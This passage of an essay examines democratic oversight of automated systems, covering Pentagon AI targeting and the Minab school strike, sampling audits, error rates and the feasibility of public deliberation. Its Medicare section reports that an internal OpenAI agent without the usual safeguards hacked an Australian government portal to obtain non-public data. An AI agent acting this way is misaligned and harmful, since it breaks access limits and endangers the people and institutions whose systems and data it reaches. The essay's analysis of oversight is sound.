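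Speed only partly explains the mistake. Satellite images suggest that by 2017 walls separated the school from the neighbouring base. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had its own website. The Pentagon therefore had at least six years to correct the record. Only the last steps were rushed, and this was partly by choice, because the attackers decided when to start the war and how many targets to strike on the first day.

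A ship's crew has much less choice when an unidentified aircraft is approaching. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship had little or no AI, and O'Connor writes that later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. A government can still decide in peacetime what a crew must check before it fires.

### What legislators can do before and after a strike

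Legislators could set limits on Maven without discussing any particular target. A law could set a maximum age for the images behind each target, require a specialist in civilian harm to review the list, and forbid the military to strike more targets than the specialists have reviewed. If, hypothetically, a specialist can review 20 targets a day, ten could review 1,000 targets in five working days before the war began, while one would need 50 days.

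The real staffing fell by about that much. Torpey reports that the civilian-harm group at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, shrank from ten people to one, and that nobody from any of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. According to Michigan Public (2026), Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent the accidental targeting of civilians, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it back sharply soon after he took office. An office that a minister can shrink at will is a weak safeguard. A cap on targets would be stronger, because a commander who wanted more strikes would have to ask for more reviewers.

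Commanders could reasonably object that such a cap would get soldiers killed if an enemy attacked without warning. The law would need an exception for self-defence, with a duty to report each use of it to the legislature within days. As with Detroit's emergency clause, officials might apply the exception too broadly, and governments that start wars often say they had to act immediately.

After a strike, a small committee can read the target file and question the officers in private, then publish its conclusions without details that would help an enemy. But voters have to trust the committee, which is close to the blind deference that Lafont criticises. Delayed disclosure reduces this problem. If the whole file became public after ten years unless the committee voted to extend the secrecy, voters could eventually find out whether the committee had told them the truth. That would be too late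 to remove the officials responsible, but the committee would know that somebody was going to check its work.

Congress has not managed anything like this for Minab, at least in public. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth in March to ask what role Maven and other AI tools had played. The Pentagon has not answered publicly, saying its investigation is continuing, although officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. A US official also told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school. A House committee can issue a subpoena, but the Democrats were in the minority and could not issue one themselves.

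Parts of the report may well deserve secrecy, such as how the United States gathers intelligence in southern Iran. It is harder to see what Iran would gain from knowing whether American officers ignored an alert. The silence is probably due partly to the need for secrecy and partly to a lack of political will.

Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, set out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. A commentary, *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), objects that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. A pause is the most demanding of these because it would take a system away from commanders in the middle of a war, which an audit by a closed committee would not do.

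Examining ordinary strikes as well as notorious ones would also help. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides. Outsiders can do some of this checking, but slowly. In November 2026 Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), on early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia years before. It found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. The Pentagon had already made Maven a "program of record", a formal long-term status, in March.

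### Too many decisions to discuss

A large social media platform may remove millions of posts in a month, and each removal is a decision about what somebody is allowed to say. Nobody could debate them all, but users, or legislators on their behalf, could discuss the rules for removal, including whether to remove bloody footage that is also evidence of a war crime.

They could also check how the platform applies its rule by reviewing a random sample of removals. If a panel reviewed 400 removals and thought 5% of them wrong, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, whether the platform had removed one million posts or a hundred million. At ten minutes each, the work would take about 67 hours, or an afternoon for 20 people. A sample is a poor way to find rare mistakes, though. A fault that affects one removal in 10,000 has only a 4% chance of appearing in a sample of 400.

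American stock exchanges have a simpler rule of this kind. If the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% it ends for the day. Computers trade too quickly for anyone to deliberate on each halt, but the thresholds are public, and the exchanges needed the regulator's approval for them. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% threshold stopped trading on four days without anyone having to decide during the panic whether the fall was bad enough.

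The exchanges adopted these thresholds after an earlier rule failed on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest point the Dow Jones index was down roughly 9% on the day, short of the 10% fall needed to trigger the old rule. People who write rules in advance have to imagine what might go wrong, and they often learn what they missed only from an accident. This is tolerable when most of the losses reverse by the end of the afternoon, but much worse when the missing rule is a limit on the age of satellite images used to target a missile strike.

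### Reasons that nobody can give

Even with unlimited time, the public could not discuss the reasons for a decision if nobody knew them. Christiano argues that people must be able to see that the state treats them as equals. He applies this to legislatures, and some political philosophers extend it to agencies and courts in what is called the publicity argument.

Premise 1: Agencies and courts have authority because they carry out what a democratic legislature has decided.

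The second premise is that people can tell whether an agency is doing this only if the agency has reasons that connect its decision to the law and the facts of the case, and people can find out those reasons.

Premise 3: Some machine-learned decisions rest on a person's statistical resemblance to other people, and nobody can fully trace how the model reached them.

Conclusion: An agency that lets such a model determine its decisions lacks democratic legitimacy, however accurate the model is.

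Speeding fines illustrate what counts as a reason in this argument. An officer can fine a driver because a camera measured her speed. It would be wrong to fine her because she drives a sports car and sports cars often speed, even if she was speeding. A model that gives a defendant a high risk score because he resembles people who reoffended relies on a similar inference.

People can be opaque too. A police officer who recognises a suspect usually cannot explain how she did it. Defenders of the publicity argument can accept this, and can accept software that does the same job, because nobody expected a reason for that step. They object when software replaces a step that officials used to justify. Even then, they would allow an opaque model if the agency publicly justified its decision to use one and people could appeal to a body that gave reasons and did not rely on such a model. Appeals against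 the results of Australia's home-support tool do not meet this standard, because the reviewer can only run the same program again.

The argument seems strongest where a decision takes away somebody's money, liberty or children. It is weaker where a score only determines whose file an official opens, because officials have always chosen some files on statistical grounds, or at random. But these two kinds of decision can be hard to separate, and the court in the SyRI case held that a risk report could significantly affect someone's private life even without a penalty.

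A common reply is that the public does not need to know how a model works if it knows what the model is for, how the agency tested it and how often it is wrong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone understood its main mechanism. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* develops a political version of this reply. She wants governments to justify a whole system, including how it distributes benefits and burdens, by standards that people have settled politically.

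Part of Pamuk's case is that the alternatives give power to the wrong people. Governments could publish technical details of their models, but the people able to use those details would mostly be experts, many of them from private companies. Another popular method is the counterfactual explanation, which tells people what would have to change for them to get a different result. Pamuk imagines a child-protection program that tells parents what to do to keep their child, such as moving house or getting mental health treatment. The explanation would help parents get the result they want, but it would also give the state more control over their lives. They would have little choice but to obey, and they could not ask why moving house would make the child safer.

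The invented welfare agency could give the kind of justification she wants. It would announce that the program exists to recover overpayments and that the agency accepts up to six needless investigations for each extra overpayment found. It would also publish the results every year. Legislators could reject that ratio without knowing anything about the model's weights.

This reply is good but incomplete, because published error rates can mislead. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 claimants have irregular work, and two opaque programs each misclassify 4,000 of the 100,000.

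| Share misclassified | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| All claimants | 4% | 4% |
| Claimants with irregular work | 4% | 40% |
| Everyone else | 4% | 2.1% |

If the agency publishes only the overall error rate, nobody can tell the programs apart, although Program B is wrong about 2,000 people with irregular work and Program A is wrong about only 200. The agency could publish a separate rate for each group, but only if somebody has thought of the group and the agency's records show who belongs to it.

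Tests can also miss rare but serious errors. A program that makes a serious error in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 tests without one (0.99^300). If the military then used it on 1,000 targets, it would make about ten serious errors. The tests would also have to resemble real conditions. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are too old to describe the present system, but a legislator who knew nothing about machine learning could have used them to question relying on Maven in bad weather.

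She could not have foreseen what happened in Minab from the same figures. A program can correctly identify a building even when the database is wrong about who uses it. An error rate covers only the task someone chose to test, so legislators need to know what that task was and which parts of the process nobody has tested.

Error rates are least useful to the person affected by a particular decision. A claimant who has lost her benefit can learn that the program is wrong 4% of the time, but not whether it is wrong about her. Error rates can therefore largely support oversight of the rule and of the choice to automate, but not of the individual decision. An agency can partly make up for this by using an opaque score only to choose which files to review, and basing any penalty on what an official finds in the file and can state as a reason.

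### People without a vote

Nobody in Minab could vote for a member of Congress, so even perfect congressional oversight of Maven would give Americans control of the system without giving any to the people under missile attack. If democratic oversight means control by the people subject to a system, moving the discussion from single strikes to general rules does not provide it here, because those people are excluded from both discussions.

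Some foreigners are easier to include in deliberation. In March 2025 the US State Department announced a policy called "Catch and Revoke", which used AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. Pamuk cites reports of 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half, and says the government did not show the students the evidence or grounds. The students had no vote, but they lived in the United States, and the government could have consulted them at a hearing, with their universities speaking for any who were afraid to appear in person.

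A government at war will not consult the people it is bombing, so outside investigators have to provide some of the oversight. In September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack in Minab. It found that the Americans had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. The mission could record this but not change how the Pentagon uses Maven. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

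Parents usually speak for their children, but relying on them is a bad idea with child-protection software, since they may be under suspicion themselves. A county could instead appoint an independent advocate for children. It could also ask young adults who went through an investigation as children about it, because they would know things about the system that caseworkers and parents don't.

Future people cannot take part at any level. An AI representative of the kind that Anthis and colleagues tested would not help much, because it would have nobody to interview. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions but cannot ask later generations what they would want. Present voters can at least avoid making their choices hard to reverse. If an agency automates its assessments and dismisses all its trained assessors, a later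 public will have the legal right to switch the program off but will hardly be able to do so in practice. Keeping some assessors and a contract that the agency can leave would make reversal easier, but it would cost money now, and later generations may never need either.

### The Medicare breach

All of this assumes that somebody tells the public, or at least a committee, that the software exists and what it has done. In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into an Australian government website, and the government did not know for almost three months. This was not automated decision-making in the usual sense, because the agent was not making decisions about anyone, but it shows how little control a democracy has over a system it does not know about.

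OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or other personal information. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament at a senator's request.

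| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

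The prime minister said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). Earlier public debate could not have prevented the breach through the usual safeguards. No Australian agency had bought the agent, so a law on prior authorisation would not have applied to it and no official would have entered it in a register. The people who chose to run it worked for an American company that Australian voters do not control.

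The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet examined the incident in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. It found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, and recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. The government has since said it will make companies report AI breaches (Reuters, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026). It also plans "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

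A deadline for reporting breaches would help, but perhaps less than expected. OpenAI had documented this breach by 12 August, so if the law had required companies to report breaches within 72 hours of discovering them, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, at least 26 days earlier than it did. That would still have been up to 57 days after the breach, because OpenAI found it only when it reviewed billions of its agents' past runs. To shorten the rest of the delay, the law would have to make companies monitor their agents while they run, at least those without the usual safeguards.

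The government was slow too. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for tips from the public, where the message sat for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The PM&C review found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, not novel incidents like this one. A reporting law should therefore name an office that must receive each report and pass it on.

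The review also acknowledges that AI developers know the most about how their models behave. If only developers monitor that behaviour, a regulator can punish a company for reporting late but may never learn that a company failed to report at all. Inspectors could look for missing reports by examining a random sample of a company's records, much as a panel could sample a platform's removals. In this case the records belonged to OpenAI, a US company, so Australian inspectors would have needed its consent or American help to see them.

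## Whether the principle survives the obstacles

Nobody could fairly blame Australian inspectors for failing to read company records that they had no power to demand. Officials sometimes defend themselves in the same way when they leave the public out of a decision. Philosophers call the underlying idea "ought implies can" and usually trace it to Immanuel Kant. As a case against democratic oversight, it runs as follows:

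1. Nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do.
2. The public cannot deliberate on this system.
3. So nobody has a duty to let the public deliberate on it.
4. So the agency may use the system without public deliberation.

Officials seldom state step 4, but they need it to justify going ahead. Where the argument goes wrong depends on the obstacle. If officials refuse to consult anyone, the public could still deliberate, so step 2 is false. If deliberation is expensive, step 2 is usually false too, although the expense may justify doing less of it. If deliberation is impossible, the first three steps may be sound, but step 4 does not follow from them.

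### Refusing to consult people

Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, accepts that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but denies that being unwilling to do something makes it impossible. His example is Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the roadside and says he is too selfish to bring himself to stop. Few people would conclude that Bill may go on dumping it. Estlund counts a person as able to do something if she would tend to succeed when she tried and did not give up. By this definition, a minister who could convene a citizens' panel by signing a letter is able to do so, however much she dislikes the idea.

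Other ministers feel the same, but that does not help her case. Estlund imagines a queue of people behind Bill, all with the same plea, and thinks each deserves the same answer. In *Precis of Utopophobia*, Estlund (2020) adds that a standard of justice can be correct even if no society is ever likely to meet it. So the fact that governments hardly ever ask for public approval is no objection to requiring it. He accepts that a society can meet a standard only if its members can do their parts. Here the parts are modest: ministers sign letters, civil servants publish test results, and some residents turn up.

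Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, objects that Bill is a poor example because he probably could go to the dump and just finds it a nuisance. Someone with a severe phobia is a better example of a person who cannot will an action, and Estlund allows that a phobia may cancel a duty. Gilabert also doubts that anyone can intentionally do what they cannot decide to do. Estlund, replying to another critic, maintains that being unable to bring oneself to act is different from being unable to act. The dispute is hard to settle but makes little difference to officials, because a minister who fears bad headlines does not have a phobia and so still has the duty on either view.

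She might deserve less blame for failing in it, though. Estlund imagines somebody who could save lives by crossing a glass bridge high above a canyon but is too afraid of heights. He ought to cross, but we might not blame him much for failing. We would blame him more if he were willing to cross only for people of his own race. A department that says it has no capacity to consult claimants, but meets software suppliers every month, is more like the man in this second case.

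### Hard limits and poor odds

Campaigners, unlike the minister, cannot sign the letter themselves. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's *Political Feasibility* distinguishes what is strictly infeasible from what is merely difficult or unlikely. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and nature, rule an outcome out, while soft constraints, such as institutions and political culture, only make it less likely. Only a hard constraint cancels a duty outright. Holding a public debate on each of 1,000 missile targets within 24 hours would run into a hard constraint, but police opposition to a hearing is only a soft one.

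Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, defends this account and notes that it treats other people's motivation as a soft constraint, but not one's own. The minister's reluctance is therefore an obstacle for campaigners but not for the minister. Similarly, a councillor who tells residents that oversight is unrealistic may only be predicting her own vote. Silva also stresses that feasibility depends on who is acting. A US senator can make a healthcare bill more likely to pass just by voting for it, whereas campaigners need far more time and money to change politicians' minds.

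People can reasonably ask for less when they are unlikely to get more. In one of Gilabert's examples, strikers may do better to demand a 10% raise than a 20% one if they are desperate and the larger raise is very unlikely. Campaigners who would probably be refused a veto might likewise ask for an independent audit, which they will probably get. Asking for less does not change what the council owes them.

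Odds also change with time. Silva observes that someone who knows no Portuguese cannot speak it fluently today, but she can study it. Gilabert concludes that we often have "dynamic duties" to make a just outcome possible later. An agency with no list of its own software cannot tell the public today which systems it runs, but it can start compiling one, and it will deserve much less sympathy if it still cannot answer next year.

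### What an agency owes when consultation costs too much

Silva discusses an objection by the philosopher David Wiens that two goals may each be affordable alone but not together. For instance, the Dutch government could easily afford a citizens' assembly on any one of its registered algorithms, but not so easily on all of them. A rich country could pay even for that if it had to. When officials say they cannot afford to consult people, they usually mean that the money has better uses, not that consultation is impossible. That may well be true, but they have to defend it by comparing the uses.

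How the comparison works depends on why democracy matters. An instrumentalist values consultation only for its results. On this view, if a panel would cost more than the harm it is likely to prevent, the agency has no duty to hold it and nothing to make up for afterwards.

A proceduralist thinks people can have a claim to consultation for its own sake, for instance because it treats them as equals. But other people have claims on the same money. Suppose 500,000 would pay ten caseworkers for a year, and that they would cut the wait for a first benefit payment from eight weeks to three. Applicants who cannot buy food also have a claim of justice, probably a stronger one, so the agency should hire the caseworkers. This argument does not apply to money the agency would otherwise spend on new office furniture.

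Philosophers call a duty *pro tanto* if other considerations can outweigh it in this way. The duty remains even when it is outweighed. A man who misses a friend's birthday dinner to drive an injured stranger to hospital has made the right choice, but he still owes his friend an apology. Gilabert similarly denies that people who rightly settle for less than the best are "off the hook". He thinks they should feel regret and try to change their circumstances so they can do better in future.

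An agency that cannot justify the cost of public participation can do something more useful than regret it. It can still give reasons for its decisions and allow review, which usually cost much less. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* treats reason-giving, participation and review as first-order requirements of public-sector AI, alongside accuracy and efficiency.

The agency's reasons for not holding a panel should include the panel's estimated cost and what the agency did with the money instead, so that people can tell whether the choice was hard or just convenient. The agency should also quickly correct its software's errors and compensate the people they harm, because those people lost the chance to object beforehand. And it should announce a date for a later review, when it will know more about the harm and may be able to afford a panel. If these measures would cost nearly as much as a panel,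 the agency should probably hold the panel instead.

Citizens bear burdens too, and these can release them from a duty altogether. Estlund accepts that a requirement can be unreasonably demanding, as it would be if people had to give up bedtime stories to earn more for the common good. A claimant who misses a hearing to put her children to bed has done nothing wrong, so the agency cannot treat her absence as consent.

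### Oversee it or do not use it

Defenders of democratic oversight can argue that an agency must either let the public oversee a high-stakes software system or not use it. A driver in thick fog is in a similar position. She cannot see the road, so perhaps she has no duty to see it, but she must stop driving.

*I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey* (Vranas, 2018) proposes that people have a duty only when they can avoid violating it. Suppose your only duty is to vaccinate somebody tomorrow if you make a vaccine today. Even if you cannot vaccinate anyone, you can obey by not making the vaccine. Similarly, an agency violates the duty "oversee it or do not use it" only by using a system that the public does not oversee. If oversight is impossible, the agency can still obey by not using the system. The impossibility of oversight therefore counts against using the system, contrary to step 4 of the argument.

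The duty binds only those who have that choice. Vranas imagines a poor woman who promises to buy her son a château in France if she wins $1,000 in the lottery. He denies that she has even a conditional duty to buy one, since $1,000 would not be nearly enough. Australia's government similarly had no power over OpenAI's agent, but OpenAI could have declined to run it, so the duty was OpenAI's.

Agencies sometimes make public deliberation impossible themselves, for example by signing a contract that keeps a model secret. *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on whether people think a duty ends when someone makes it impossible for himself to fulfil. Adams has promised to meet a friend for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version, his car breaks down at 11.45, and 68% of participants denied that he still ought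 to meet his friend at noon. In the other, he stays at home until 11.45 because he does not want to go, and can no longer get there in time. In that case, 60% said that he still ought to meet his friend at noon.

Henne and colleagues conclude that "ought" does not imply "can" and that blame influences these judgments more than ability does. A 60% majority is a fairly weak reason to give up the principle, and some participants may have meant only that Adams had behaved badly. But Vranas keeps the principle and reaches a similar practical result. On his view, someone who deliberately misses a flight to a wedding no longer has a duty to attend, but is still to blame and usually acquires new duties to make up for it. An agency that has signed away its right to explain a model should at least try to renegotiate the contract.

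*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that software can never legitimately make decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgments that nobody can fully specify in advance. Authority for these decisions has to trace back to a human who can bear responsibility. Having one AI system review another does not help, because it lengthens the chain of authority without ending it at a person.

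The list is too long to work as a ban. A parking fine is coercive, but it would be odd to forbid a computer to issue one. Having a responsible person in the chain is also not the same as democratic oversight, since that person may answer only to a manager. It seems better to apply "oversee it or do not use it" where a system could do severe harm, and to require oversight of the rule and of the choice to automate, rather than of each case. Such oversight is usually possible, so the duty would forbid fewer systems than one might expect, mainly those whose purpose, rules or error rates an agency cannot reveal to anyone outside it.

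### Objections to refusing the software

If an agency gives up its software, people will make the decisions instead, and the public may have no more control over their decisions than over the software's. For example, nobody voted on how much weight a caseworker should give to a messy kitchen. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests that researchers might eventually be able to examine an AI system's reasoning more deeply than anyone can examine human thought. It adds that courts and Congress could get inexpensive expert help by asking AI systems about an agency's decision.

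This objection is right that the old process has to face the same test: who can find out how it works, who can change it, and how far a single mistake spreads. Caseworkers often do fairly well on the last point, because a careless caseworker affects only her own cases, while a bad threshold in the software affects everyone's. If caseworkers do badly on all three, refusing the software protects nobody, and the agency should use whichever process the public can more easily inspect and reverse. But a model that outsiders could inspect is no better overseen than a caseworker until someone outside the agency actually inspects it.

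Refusing to use an automated system may also lead to deaths. Suppose an ambulance service tests a program that ranks emergency calls by urgency. Nobody can explain the rankings, but the trial suggests that the program would prevent 30 deaths a year. If that estimate is right, waiting two years for a model that people can explain would result in 60 more deaths.

Stronger claims can override both the duty to consult and the duty not to use a system, and saving 60 lives may well be enough. But the 30 is a net figure. The program might prevent 50 deaths and cause 20 others, perhaps among callers with little English whose calls it ranks too low. Whether that exchange is acceptable is not a medical question, and people can debate it without understanding the model. A sensible compromise would let the service start at once, under an approval that expires after six months, and use that time to find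 out who gains and who loses.

In war, an adversary may go on using systems that one's own side refuses. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, describe three cyber operations that escaped legislative review:

- No congressional committee received a briefing on the authorisation of Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, before its deployment.
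- No Russian legislative body reviewed the ability of NotPetya to spread by itself before it did an estimated $10 billion of damage across 65 countries.
- No oversight committee reviewed China's authorisation of Volt Typhoon, an intrusion into American networks.

These cases partly support the objection, since a country that waits for its legislature may face opponents who act without waiting. But Stuxnet took years to prepare, so American officials had time to brief a few legislators in private. Malik and colleagues propose a framework for notifying legislatures, which would demand much less of a government than a public debate. The objection is strongest for defences that must act within seconds, such as those that shoot down missiles, but a government can seek approval for the rules governing them in peacetime. The objection is very weak outside war and espionage, because no foreign power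 gains an advantage when, for example, a Dutch town stops scoring its residents for fraud.

A private briefing with a 2% chance of preventing a disaster is worth an hour of a committee's time, even though legislators may doubt that it would catch anything. In a similar case, Gilabert imagines a psychopath who will kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack. You plainly have a duty to pick a card, even though it would be awkward to say that you have a duty to draw the jack.

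### Why a token consultation can be worse than none

Officials who will not share power often offer a public meeting instead, but this may not be better than nothing. In their 1956 theory of the second best, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that when one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting all the others is not necessarily the best option.

Wiens (2019) quotes two everyday illustrations in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*. Amartya Sen points out that someone who prefers red wine to white may prefer either to a mixture, although the mixture is closer to red than white wine is. Robert Goodin imagines a buyer who wants a new silver Rolls-Royce but cannot get one. A new silver Ford has two of the three features he wanted, but he may be happier with a year-old black Mercedes.

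Real oversight gives people information, discussion and the power to refuse. A meeting without the power to refuse keeps two of the three, like the Ford, but it may do harm by making other checks less likely. Suppose an agency consults nobody about a faulty program, and there is a 30% chance that a court, an auditor or a journalist will force it to fix the fault. Now suppose it holds a token meeting. The meeting has a 5% chance of persuading the agency to fix the fault, but it also reassures everyone else, so the later chance falls to 15%. The total chance of a repair is

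0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15 ≈ 19%

The meeting has made things worse. With different numbers it would help, particularly if it left a public record that people could use in a later challenge.

Residents who boycott such a meeting do not give up their claim to be consulted. Estlund discusses Professor Procrastinate, who ought to accept a book review and write it, but will never write it if he accepts. Perhaps he should decline, but he still has a duty to accept and write it. Likewise, a city that is certain to ignore its panel may do better not to convene one, but it still has a duty to convene one and listen.

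None of this is a reason to reject every imperfect arrangement. In a model by Wiens, the value of a society is its freedom, equality and security multiplied together, *f* × *e* × *s*, and the three compete so that *f* + *e*²*s*² = 1. The best society has *f* ≈ 0.67 and *e* = *s* ≈ 0.76. If equality and security require giving up more freedom, so that *f* + 2*e*²*s*² = 1, the best available society has the same freedom but somewhat less equality and security, about 0.64 of each. The surprising results arise when something prevents the right balance between two of the goods.

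A tight budget is a reason to hold a smaller or shorter panel, which should still do some good. A refusal to share power is more dangerous because it lets people discuss decisions while giving them little influence over them. Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that the achievable state closest to the ideal may be the best one, if we describe states by what is valuable in itself and if more of each good is always better. By that standard, a powerless meeting is not close to the ideal, because it has the outward form of real oversight but not its influence.

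### The ambulance program under each obstacle

Suppose the head of the ambulance service will not publish the results of its program's trial because she fears bad headlines. She is able to publish them, so her fear does not lessen her duty to do so. The regional council cannot remove her fear, but it can withhold the program's funding until the results are out. It should not accept demonstrations by the supplier instead.

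Next, suppose she is willing, but a citizens' assembly would cost 600,000. That money would otherwise pay for an extra ambulance crew for a year, which would prevent three deaths. The assembly has a 10% chance of finding a fault that causes 20 deaths a year and getting the service to fix it. If somebody else would have found the fault after a year, the assembly would save two lives on average, so an instrumentalist would choose the crew. If the fault would have lasted three years, the assembly would save six on average and be the better choice.

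A proceduralist could also choose the crew, since people who have had heart attacks have a strong claim to an ambulance. The service would then have to publish an account of its choice, investigate quickly whenever a family thinks the program ranked a call too low, and compensate the family if they are right. Within a year it should also hold a smaller panel that includes people who speak little English.

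Finally, deliberation may seem impossible. Nobody can debate a call while the caller waits, but residents can discuss the longest acceptable wait and whether a caller's age should affect priority. The opaque model is a more serious problem. If the service can test the model separately for groups such as elderly callers and callers with little English, and publish the results, the public can judge the model's goals and mistakes. The council could then approve the model for a limited time.

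If the service cannot run such tests, or the supplier forbids it to publish the results, outsiders cannot tell whom the program leaves waiting. The service should then keep its human dispatchers, unless the trial shows that the program saves so many more lives that it should be used anyway. If the only obstacle is a secrecy clause in the supplier's contract, the service can refuse to sign until the supplier removes it.
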